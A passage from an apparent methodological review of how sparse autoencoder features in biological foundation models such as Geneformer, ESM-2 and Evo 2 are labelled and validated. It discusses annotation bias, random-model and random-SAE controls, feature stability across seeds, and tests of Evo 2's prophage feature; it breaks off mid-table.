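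Their influenza example shows how this happens. Biologists have known since 1981 that infected people produce interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that switches on defensive genes. But the term "response to interferon-gamma" entered the Gene Ontology only in 2008, and up to 2011 curators had attached it to just 15 genes. Two of these were among the 967 genes in the influenza list, compared with about 0.7 expected by chance, so the match wasn't significant. By 2012 the term had 87 genes and the match was significant. Tomczak and colleagues suggest that the 2009 influenza pandemic drew more research to these genes.

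For lists from lung and pancreatic cancer, individual terms kept switching between significant and non-significant from year to year. If a feature's match only just passes the threshold, its label could easily disappear with the next update. Kendiukhov names the five databases used in the enrichment test but gives no release dates, so anyone who repeats the analysis may get different labels and be unable to tell why.

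### Annotations that come from sequence

Some annotations and some features depend on the same information, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Tomczak and colleagues report that software had assigned 57% of human Gene Ontology annotations by January 2015. Such software often gives a protein a term because its sequence resembles those of proteins that already have the term, and Swiss-Prot's curators sometimes do the same. Protein language models also learn from sequences, and Simon and Zou cite evidence that they mainly store coevolutionary patterns, which are combinations of residues that evolution has preserved together. If a feature detects the same pattern as the annotation software, the two will agree whether or not the proteins perform the function.

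Suppose a database lists 100 proteins as active enzymes. Biologists tested ten of them, and the other 90 are listed because they resemble those ten. 18 of the 90 have lost their activity, but nobody knows this. A feature that responds to the family's sequence activates on all 100 proteins and has an F1 of 1. A feature that distinguishes working enzymes activates on only 82, so its recall is 0.82 and its F1 is 0.90. The feature that reproduces the database's errors therefore scores higher.

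This circularity affects the four claims differently. It doesn't weaken the claim that the feature coincides with the annotation, and it can help show that the model learned a pattern, because the software's rule explicitly describes a sequence pattern to compare with the feature. But it greatly weakens the claim that the proteins have the function, since only the ten experiments provide evidence for that. The check against InterPro has the same limit. InterPro identifies domains by comparing a protein's sequence with statistical models of known families, so its agreement with feature 436 confirms that the protein has a sequence like those of known peptidases, but not that it cuts other proteins.

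Single-cell models have a similar problem with annotations based on expression data. These include STRING's co-expression evidence and Gene Ontology annotations that curators based on a gene's expression pattern. A feature may match these annotations only because the model and the database both captured the same co-expression.

### Choosing features by their labels

Annotation also influences which features researchers study. To test what a feature does in a model, they often start with clearly labeled features, so any general conclusion applies only to features of that kind. For example, Kendiukhov's main ablation test in Geneformer used 50 richly annotated features. The test required some selection of this kind because it compared the effect on genes in a feature's annotated set with the effect on other genes, and an unannotated feature has no such set.

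In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced the effects of all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough. An earlier experiment had traced only 30 features per layer, chosen from the most richly annotated. Kendiukhov set each feature to zero in 20 K562 cells and measured how the features in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. A connection counted if the change was larger than half a standard deviation and consistent across cells. This gave 1,393,850 connections, or about 343 per feature, and the most connected feature had 2,138.

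Of the 20 most connected features, eight had no annotation. Among all 4,065 features, 46.2% had none, so a random 20 would include about nine unannotated features, and would include eight or fewer 37% of the time. The count therefore doesn't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that unannotated features dominate the layer's connections. Kendiukhov also calls it a striking sign of annotation bias, which is partly right, because a study limited to annotated features would have missed all eight, however important they were.

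Kendiukhov's own data contradict the conclusion that unannotated features dominate. The two most connected features both have labels, and the eight unannotated ones account for 39% of the connections among the top 20. Kendiukhov also found no significant difference in annotation rate between the 100 most connected features and the rest. In a separate experiment, seven of 14 features chosen because their activity followed the maturation of immune cells had no annotation. Both results suggest that annotation is a poor indicator of a feature's influence, which is a reason not to select features by it.

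It is also hard to tell whether the earlier selection distorted the results. The 30 annotated features averaged 1,737 connections each, five times the average in the exhaustive study. But the earlier experiment measured 12 later layers instead of three, so the averages per layer are closer, at 145 and 114. It also used 200 cells per feature rather than 20, which may explain the remaining gap.

Whether a feature counts as unannotated also depends on the labelling procedure. For this study, Kendiukhov tested the 50 genes whose embeddings were closest to each feature's direction against three databases, whereas the atlas used the 20 most strongly activated genes and five databases. Some of the eight features might get a label under the atlas's procedure. A label isn't always informative, however. The fifth most connected feature is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", although its activity came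 from laboratory-grown leukaemia cells. Ryan and colleagues note that pathway names often reflect how biologists first came to describe a pathway, and this feature may respond to ordinary human genes that KEGG's curators placed on the herpes map.

Researchers can also use annotations to choose an SAE before they examine individual features. Simon and Zou, for example, kept the SAE in each layer that best matched Swiss-Prot. This is a sensible way to find an interpretable SAE, but it could exclude one that better represents unrecorded biology.

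Selecting features by label can then make the databases more uneven. Haynes and colleagues describe this already happening with ordinary gene lists, where researchers run an enrichment test, follow up the annotated genes behind the top terms, and publish results that add to those genes' annotations. By contrast, they used expression data to link PTK7, a little-studied gene, to lung cancer. By 2018, a drug aimed at its protein had completed an early clinical trial. If biologists follow up only labelled SAE features, they will probably miss genes like PTK7.

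### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to extend the random-list control for enrichment tests by matching the random lists to the feature's genes on number of annotations as well as expression. Researchers would keep the feature's label only if few of, say, 1,000 of these random lists had an equally strong match.

Random gene lists are useful even without matching. The paper on the enrichment tool *Enrichr* reports that some terms always ranked near the top regardless of the input genes, and that terms with few genes could rank too high. *GeneWalk identifies relevant gene functions for a biological context* describes the opposite bias, in which Fisher's test overstates the significance of terms with many genes. Because the direction of the bias is hard to predict, measuring it with random lists is safer than assuming a correction.

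Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks, matched to the real one by each gene's number of partners, and checked how well each network predicted a given term. The real network predicted one term with an AUC of 0.78, but about 3.5% of the random networks did at least as well. It predicted another term with an AUC of 0.67, and fewer than 0.1% of the random networks did as well. The second result is therefore better evidence that the particular connections mattered, despite its lower AUC.

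Matching can also overcorrect. If few expressed genes have as many annotations as CDK1, and most of those take part in cell division too, the matched random lists will be full of cell-division genes and a real cell-cycle feature will not stand out from them. And matching cannot produce a label for a feature whose genes have no annotations.

A second remedy is to use only annotations with experimental evidence codes, which removes most of the circularity for protein models. For single-cell models, researchers would also have to drop the codes for expression patterns, which Phan and colleagues included in their experimental group. Using only experimental annotations does little to reduce the unevenness, however. Haynes and colleagues found similar Gini coefficients for every class of evidence, and Phan and colleagues got their high values from experimental annotations alone. The restriction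 also leaves fewer annotations to match, so more features will have no label.

A third approach is to label features with an old database release and test the labels on a newer one. Suppose five of a feature's 20 genes were annotated with a term in 2015. Researchers could then check how many of the other 15 curators have since added to the term, compared with similar genes outside the feature. If curators have added three of the 15 (20%) but only 2% of the similar genes, the label predicted annotations that they hadn't yet recorded.

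Function prediction already has a test of this kind. In the first Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, teams submitted predictions and the organisers waited for new annotations to appear. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* found that predictions still tended to do better for terms with more multifunctional genes (rank correlation about 0.30). This is expected because new annotations go mostly to genes that already have many. It may take years before a label for little-studied genes can be tested. The method also works poorly for labels written by a language model, because the model's training data may have included the newer research.

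Kendiukhov does not describe any of these three controls in the enrichment procedure, and neither do Simon and Zou in their main methods. Some studies have taken smaller steps. Schuster used only the genes in the dataset as the background, and Simon and Zou's InterPro lookups at least show whether a missing match is a gap in Swiss-Prot. A control with matched random lists would require only the existing gene lists and some computing time, so its absence is hard to excuse for an atlas of more than 100,000 features.

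### What biased labels leave intact

A feature can capture a real pattern even if its label is biased. The 967 influenza genes responded to infection just as strongly in the years when no interferon term matched them. The genes of Geneformer's mitosis feature would still be most active in dividing cells if nobody had compiled a list of mitosis genes. Researchers can study a feature's activations directly when its label is wrong or missing.

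This is a good defence of individual features if evidence other than annotations supports the pattern, but a much weaker defence of statistics that count labels. Differences in how well studied the features' genes are could produce both the gap in annotation rates between Geneformer and scGPT and the dip in Geneformer's middle layers. Comparing the average number of annotations per gene across layers and models would be a quick first check.

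## Random baselines and the reproducibility of features

A feature can receive a biological label even if the model has learned nothing, because the pattern may already be present in the input or the labelling procedure may find a match for almost any feature. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with a randomised model or a randomised SAE. They can also retrain the SAE from a different random starting point to see whether the same features appear.

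### Shuffling the weights of ESM-2

For the control mentioned earlier, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias vector of ESM-2. This kept the architecture and the values themselves but removed whatever depended on their arrangement. In the shuffled model, they found hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for a Swiss-Prot concept.

ESM-2 begins by giving each amino acid its own vector. Shuffling replaces these twenty vectors with others that are still distinct, and the random layers that follow transform them without erasing the differences, so an SAE can find a direction for each amino acid. A label such as "active on cysteine" is therefore no evidence of learning. Jedryszek and Crook's 17 claims about amino acids might well hold in an untrained Boltz-1, and the cytosine feature that Guan and colleagues found in HyenaDNA might appear in an untrained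 version of that model.

The absence of Swiss-Prot matches in the shuffled models rules out two other explanations for Simon and Zou's labels. One is that knowing the amino acid at each position is enough to match the annotations. Trained features matched concepts including disulfide bonds, which join cysteines, and proline-rich regions. If the shuffled models had features for cysteine and proline, as seems likely, those features did not reach an F1 of 0.5 for either concept. The other explanation is that 22 million comparisons will always produce some matches, but almost the same search on the shuffled models produced none.

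Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer for the real model but six for the shuffled one, and they probably chose the range of training settings to suit the real model. These differences are unlikely to matter, since they found thousands of matches for the real model and none for the shuffled one.

The control doesn't show what the model learned, because shuffling would remove both a feature that recognises the kinase family by its sequence and one that represents catalysis. A stricter baseline would be an SAE trained on short stretches of raw sequence, without a language model. If it also produced a kinase feature, the pattern would be simple enough to find in the sequences directly, and the label would be little evidence of what ESM-2 adds. Simon and Zou also report the control only for matches to annotations and amino acids, so it doesn't test Claude's descriptions.

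### Randomised language models

Descriptions written by an AI model did much worse in a similar test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained word vectors and randomized the other weights in the same way. The third was Pythia before training.

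For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used the description to judge which highlighted words in new texts activated the feature. The scores for these judgments were similar for the trained and random models in many settings, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's fixed vector with a new random vector at every occurrence.

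Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already present in text. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ has few non-zero entries. A random layer that multiplies by $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so an SAE can still find the concepts. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that such networks may even make the data look sparser.

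Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, the spread of each feature's activation over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, which fits with features becoming more abstract, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Those features get good descriptions because "active on the word *percent*" is easy to write and verify. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

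This helps explain why Simon and Zou's control had such a different result. ESM-2 has only about twenty common input tokens, and no Swiss-Prot concept covers every cysteine or every glycine, so a feature for a single token fails the Swiss-Prot test but passes the description test. Simon and Zou also used the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, and Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were small. We can't tell from either result how a shuffled ESMC would score. Running Biohub's GPT-5 agents on a shuffled ESMC would show how many of the 16,113 categorised features depend on training.

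Single-cell models resemble language models more closely in this respect, because they have tens of thousands of input tokens, one for each gene. None of the analyses that Kendiukhov lists for the atlas uses a randomised Geneformer or scGPT, but an untrained model could plausibly produce a convincing label. Random attention would spread fairly evenly over a cell's genes, so every position would receive roughly the average of the cell's gene vectors. That average differs between dividing and resting cells because they express different genes. An SAE could then learn a feature that is active on every gene in a dividing cell.

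If we averaged this feature's activation for each gene, MKI67 and TOP2A would rank near the top because they appear mostly in dividing cells, while a housekeeping gene would have a lower average because it appears in all cells. The enrichment test would then return "cell cycle" even though the model had never been trained. This may be rare in practice, but measuring how often it happens requires a randomised Geneformer.

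### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised part of the SAE. This tests whether the SAE's features have to be learned, rather than whether the model learned anything. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder gives every feature a random direction that never changes. The encoder, which decides where each feature is active, trains as usual.
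- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions but lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder again trains as usual.
- The frozen encoder fixes the random weights that decide which inputs activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The main results look bad for SAEs because the best baseline scored about as well as a fully trained SAE on all three measures. On interpretability, which is the accuracy of predictions made from a feature's description, the baseline scored 0.87 and the SAE 0.90. On probing, which measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, the baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72, where guessing would score 0.50. On editing, which measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country,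 without altering others, the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72.

However, different baselines supplied these scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
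| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE on both probing and editing. Across all models and baselines that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs each.

The two decoder baselines are also less random than their names suggest. In both, the encoder can still learn where a feature is active, which is what a label describes. The soft-frozen decoder directions can learn too. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The frozen encoder is the closest counterpart to a random labelled feature, and about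 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability in a test where guessing scores 0.5. That share is lower than one would expect from the 0.87, but still too high to treat a good description as proof that the SAE learned the feature.

These results do not show what would happen with protein features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high probing scores partly to dictionary size, because some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. Simon and Zou also picked the best features from a large dictionary, but an F1 above 0.5 for a rare annotation is much harder to reach by chance than good accuracy on a common concept. Their control does not settle the question because they shuffled ESM-2, not the SAE. Training a frozen-encoder SAE on the real ESM-2 would show how many of the 143 concepts random feature detectors can match.

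Learned features clearly matter for at least one kind of task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random dictionary on matching tasks, giving rare features more weight in both. The trained SAE did better, although the two had almost the same average number of active features (about 123 and 128). The paper attributes its results to the learned features. The match in sparsity was imperfect, because 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

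Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. Some features were thousands of times more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features.

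The bias towards common features is a concern for biology because catalytic residues and short motifs are rare. The recovery rates probably don't apply directly to biological models. When 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 typically shift the reading of a feature of strength 1 by about 0.44. With 32 active directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions, the shift is about 0.16, so the features should be easier to separate. But biological concepts often occur together, which makes separation harder, and the artificial data left this out. TopK's advantage disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved from artificial data to Gemma, so Kendiukhov's use of TopK provides little reassurance.

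### Why passing a control is not enough

A control can reject only the kind of error it imitates. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this with SAEs trained on two small Pythia models. It labelled each feature with the next word whose frequency increased most, relative to its usual level, where the feature was active. An enrichment above four counted as a match. All 16 deliberately meaningless candidates failed this test. They were random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of features and features that were almost never active.

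Among the real features that passed, the paper checked the most enriched ones on separate data. It removed each feature from the model's activations and measured whether predictions of its word suffered more than other predictions. They did for 45% of the 405 features that the test could evaluate, compared with 0.5% for other features with similar activity but different labels. Enrichment was therefore informative, but more than half of the labels got no support from the removal test, even though the usual reasoning would treat them as trustworthy.

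Some of that shortfall could come from the removal test missing real effects. The paper checked the test with directions built to influence the chosen word, and in the smaller model it detected 90% of them. Enriched features passed 40% of the time in that model, so correcting for missed effects would raise the rate only to about 44%. However, real features may have weaker effects than the constructed directions, which would make them harder to detect. In the larger model, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so they could not validate the test. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Failing the removal test therefore does not prove that the model doesn't use a feature.

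The meaningless candidates were also easy to reject. Even the noisy copies kept little of the original feature's enrichment. Simon and Zou's shuffled model has the same weakness as a control for more specific labels. If a kinase active-site label is wrong, the feature most likely marks some other conserved part of the kinase family. A good control for that error would be a different feature active on the same proteins but away from the active site. Such a feature would probably match Swiss-Prot's kinase domain just as well, and shuffled weights cannot produce it.

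The same paper found that a test used on protein models fails even simple controls. The test compared the internal representations of ESM-2 models using two scores and accepted a proposed mapping between them if either score was high. One score, centred kernel alignment, measures the overall similarity of two sets of representations and ignores the mapping. Randomly rotating the mapping therefore destroyed the correspondence but left this score unchanged, and the test accepted 12 of 15 false mappings. A high similarity score between two protein models is thus no evidence that a particular feature in one corresponds to a particular feature in the other.

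### Are 99.8% of features invisible to older methods?

Kendiukhov's main evidence for superposition is a comparison with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD describes a set of vectors with perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the data vary along each. Kendiukhov took the top 50 axes in each Geneformer layer and counted a feature as aligned if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of them. Only 189 of 82,525 features were aligned. Kendiukhov calls the remaining 99.8% "invisible" to SVD and says this confirms massive superposition.

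A low match rate is largely built into this comparison. The squared cosines between one axis and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. A cosine above 0.7 contributes more than 0.49 to that sum, so at most two perpendicular directions can be that close to one axis. If a layer had 1,152 perpendicular features, at most 100 of them (8.7%) could align with the 50 axes, whatever the model had learned.

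Geneformer's SAEs have 4,608 features per layer, which cannot all be perpendicular in 1,152 dimensions, so more than two can lie close to the same axis. For all of them to align, about 92 features would have to surround each axis, with an average cosine of at least 0.48 to one another. This is possible in principle, but little in an SAE's training would favor dozens of directions that overlap so much.

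Essentially 100% of the features in a random dictionary would also be "invisible", because the chance that a random direction in 1,152 dimensions has a cosine above 0.7 with a given axis is less than $10^{-100}$. We therefore can't use the 99.8% figure to tell thousands of biological concepts from noise. If anything, the 189 aligned features are evidence that the dictionary isn't random.

"Invisible" is also inaccurate, because a feature made of three SVD axes in equal parts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, even though those three axes describe it completely. All 1,152 axes describe every feature and every activation exactly. Kendiukhov also reports that the SAEs explain 77–85% of the variance and the top 50 axes only 31–38%, but each SAE can use a different 32 of its 4,608 features at each position, while SVD uses the same 50 axes throughout.

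The annotation rates are more informative. Only 14.3% of the aligned features had a database match, compared with 52.5% of the others, so the directions of greatest variance may reflect something other than known gene sets. But these rates describe SAE features that lie near an SVD axis, not the axes themselves. A fairer comparison would apply the same enrichment test to the SVD axes and the SAE features, much as the AIDO.Cell project report did with independent component analysis. Superposition may still explain Geneformer's activations, but the alignment results don't establish that.

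### Training the same SAE again

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recover the model's own concepts, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs with different seeds on the same language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

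Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs for each of several values of $k$, the number of active features, and required a stable feature to have a match in all three. Both groups matched features by decoder direction alone, with a threshold of 0.7.

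| Study | Model | SAE | Share of features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 features | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 features | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, $k=64$ | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | L1 penalty, about 62 active | 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | TopK, $k=64$ | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | TopK, $k=128$ | 56% |
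| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | TopK, $k=256$ | 3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the models and definitions differ, but some patterns hold across studies. L1 penalties give more reproducible features than TopK, though Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 models explain less of the variance. Allowing more active features makes TopK less stable. The collapse at $k=256$ is partly due to features that were rarely or never active, but only about 16% of the remaining features recurred.

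Chance does not explain the features that do recur. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, no feature had a match above 0.7. Real matched pairs were also active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90.

A feature that doesn't recur can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that had no similar feature in the second SAE, yet its description scored 0.87. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that this happens because several related concepts can share a small region of the activation space, which different SAEs divide differently. In their simplest example, 20 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs consistently found the plane, but any one feature within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region.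 Removing these features harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Three of Simon and Zou's features activate at different places around the kinase binding site. A second SAE might divide the same region by kinase subfamily instead, and the labels would change even though ESM-2 had not. The claim that ESM-2's activations distinguish kinase binding sites could still hold after the SAE is retrained, even if the claim that ESM-2 has three kinase features does not. Features are therefore safer for describing one SAE than for counting the concepts in a model or in biology.

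The known patterns suggest which biological SAEs are most likely to have unstable features. Simon and Zou used an L1 penalty, which favours stability. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues used BatchTopK, which was no more stable than TopK in GPT-2. Kendiukhov used TopK with a low $k$ and a fairly small dictionary, both of which favour stability, but trained on only one million positions per layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found more unstable features after short training, and their shortest reported run used ten million positions. Even at ten billion, about 8% of features remained unstable.

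Seed dependence also complicates one of the atlas's findings. Kendiukhov reports that only 2–3% of features have a match in the next layer and concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological content at every layer. But each layer's SAE was trained separately, so some features would fail to match even if the two layers held identical information. Training two SAEs on the same layer would show how many. If those two shared 50% of their features, the 2–3% would still indicate a real change between layers, but it would be almost no evidence of one if they shared only 5%.

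Checking whether features recur across seeds can reveal problems that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most features no longer recurred, although many still had high description scores. The test may work less well for protein models, because SAEs trained on a shuffled ESM-2 could find the same twenty amino acids with every seed. Features for a laboratory batch or a contaminating virus could also recur, because they reflect real regularities in the data.

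It would be useful to compare biological labels as well as feature directions after retraining. Researchers could train five SAEs, label each one independently, and report how many contain a feature for the Nudix box or mitosis and how closely those features agree on the active residues or genes. The SAEs that Simon and Zou trained but didn't select could give a first estimate of which labels depend on the training run, although they differ in training settings as well as starting weights.

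## Whether a label holds for new genomes and protein families

Researchers usually propose a label after looking at a few well-studied organisms or protein families, so the label can fail on others even if the feature reappears in every retrained SAE. One group labelled feature 19746 of Evo 2 from its activity in *E. coli* and other bacteria, and a second group then tested it on 80 genomes.

### Evo 2's prophage feature

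Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Some insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome, where it is called a prophage. Brixi and colleagues used contrastive search and found that feature 19746 is active on the annotated prophages of a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, including a defective one, CPZ-55.

The feature is also active in CRISPR arrays, which bacteria use as a record of past infections. An array contains many copies of one short repeat, separated by short sequences called spacers, many of which bacteria copy from phages. Brixi and colleagues found that the feature was active on the spacers of *E. coli*, on scrambled spacers they made, and just after the array's last repeat, where there is no spacer.

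The Evo 2 paper infers that the model associates spacers with phages and has not directly memorised phage sequences. The feature's activity on scrambled spacers supports part of this, because those spacers presumably match no real phage and so memory of a particular phage can't explain the activity. But Evo 2's training data include both bacterial and phage genomes, and the feature could still depend on memorised phage genes when it is active on a prophage.

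The CRISPR results could also mean that the feature tracks position within an array. The spacer's sequence made no obvious difference, and the feature also fired after the last repeat, where there was no spacer. In all these places, a repeat has just ended. Evo 2 processes DNA in one direction, so at that point it has no input showing whether another spacer follows. A feature that detects the end of a CRISPR repeat would give the same results without any connection to phages.

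The position reading can't explain the feature's activity on prophages, which don't usually contain CRISPR arrays. The feature might respond to two separate things, or to something prophages and spacers have in common, such as DNA that is hard to predict from its surroundings. Steering could help separate these possibilities. If raising the feature in ordinary bacterial DNA made Evo 2 generate phage genes, that would favour the phage reading, whereas a spacer-length stretch followed by a CRISPR repeat would favour the position reading.

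The feature's activity outside CRISPR arrays also leaves some doubt about the label "prophage". Brixi and colleagues found the feature active in regions that geNomad, a program for detecting viral DNA, had not identified as phage. These regions contained genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that insert or flip pieces of DNA. Prophages have such genes, but so do other mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that can move within or between genomes. "Mobile element" might therefore be the better label.

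### The LAMBDA test

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had located 386 prophages. The feature cleanly marked the prophages in some genomes, but in others it had a noisy baseline or was active in scattered places unrelated to prophages.

They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes, including true negatives (TN):

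$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The feature averaged 0.636 on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. A classifier that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Evo 2's activations averaged 0.680, and geNomad, the best conventional tool, averaged 0.794.

To see what these scores mean in practice, suppose we divide a genome into 1,000 stretches, 40 of which belong to prophages, and each detector produces as many false positives as false negatives.

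| Prophage stretches found (of 40) | False alarms | Accuracy | MCC | Nearest LAMBDA result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14 | 97.2% | 0.64 | Feature 19746 |
| 28 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.69 | Evo 2 classifier |
| 32 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.79 | geNomad |

A detector that never finds anything would be 96% accurate, so accuracy barely separates these detectors from a useless one. In the table, the feature scores not far below the classifier, which is a good result for a single feature because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled phage and bacterial sequences. The feature scores higher than two of the conventional tools, PhiSpy (0.585) and VirSorter2 (0.387).

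However, the average is a poor guide to a new genome. A feature that scores 0.9 in two thirds of genomes and 0.1 in the rest would average 0.63, about the same as one that scores 0.63 everywhere. In the first case, someone annotating a newly sequenced bacterium would need to know which group its genome belongs to.

The score also depends on how the signals are processed. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled them within each genome, smoothed them, merged nearby hits and removed short ones, which raised the Evo 2 classifier's score from 0.439 to 0.680. They searched for the best settings for each model and don't mention using separate genomes for the search, so the final scores may be slightly too high. But the comparison may favour conventional tools, because about 300 of the 386 prophages come from a collection that developers of such tools have long used, and the developers of one tool, PHASTER,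 annotated another 23.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons why the feature works unevenly. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread the prophage signal over several features, of which Brixi and colleagues labelled only one. Comparing the feature with the classifier genome by genome could help decide between these explanations. If the classifier works well where the feature is noisy, Evo 2's activations contain the information and this feature misses it. If both fail in the same genomes, Evo 2 probably never learned to recognise those prophages.

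A separate LAMBDA test supports the claim that Evo 2 learned something about phages in training. Lindsey and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to tell phage fragments from bacterial ones, and reached an MCC of 0.974 with the trained Evo 2 on 8,000-base fragments. With a randomly initialised Evo 2, they reached 0.704. When they shuffled the bases within each fragment, which keeps the proportion of G and C, the score fell to 0.123. The untrained model must therefore preserve something beyond base composition, perhaps how often certain short sequences occur. The comparison with the untrained model used whole activation vectors, so it doesn't show how much of feature 19746 comes from training.

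### Candidate prophages outside the annotations

Some apparent false positives could be prophages that the experts missed. Lindsey and colleagues pooled the predictions of seventeen models and found 305 regions that at least two models had flagged and that overlapped no annotated prophage. They reviewed all of them by hand:

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
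| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or similar mobile element | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

The 22 likely phages are discoveries of the pooled models, and feature 19746 did not find them by itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many of them it flagged. Agreement between models wasn't a reliable guide either. Among the regions that at least ten models supported, only nine were likely phages. (The paper gives the size of this group as 22, but its verdicts add up to 27.)

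The review is biased towards phages that resemble known ones. A region counted as a likely phage only if at least 10% of its genes were recognised structural genes, such as those for a phage's head or tail. A phage whose genes match nothing in the databases would probably be labelled "weak phage signal" or "unlikely phage". The 47 islands and similar elements also show how easily a detector can confuse prophages with other mobile DNA. Researchers could settle feature 19746's label by comparing its activity on annotated prophages with its activity on other annotated mobile elements.

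### How new a genome is

The LAMBDA genomes were a new test of the label, but Evo 2's training data probably included many of them or their close relatives. Brixi and colleagues tested their exon and intron features on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data, and found that the features successfully marked its genes. But mammoth DNA is almost identical to elephant DNA, so this test is much weaker if Evo 2 was trained on an elephant genome.

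Their coding-sequence feature (15680) passed a more demanding test. They chose it for its activity on human genes, and it was also active on *E. coli* genes. Most human and bacterial genes have no recognisable similarity in their DNA, so a feature that had memorised human gene families would not be active on both. It must respond to something that coding sequences share across very distant organisms, such as the three-base pattern of the genetic code.

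### Function or family

In proteins, too, a feature that is active on a set of related enzymes could be tracking either their family or their function, as with the pseudokinases. Testing the feature on relatives that have lost the function, and on unrelated proteins that share it, can distinguish between these possibilities.

Simon and Zou's feature 436 is active on the peptidase S1 domain. Both trypsin, a digestive enzyme that cuts other proteins, and haptoglobin, a blood protein, have this domain. Haptoglobin descends from the same ancestor as trypsin but has lost the catalytic residues and does not cut proteins. Subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme, cuts proteins with the same three catalytic residues as trypsin, but it has a different fold and evolved separately.

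| Protein | Related to trypsin | Cuts proteins | A family feature would be | A function feature would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trypsin | Yes | Yes | Active | Active |
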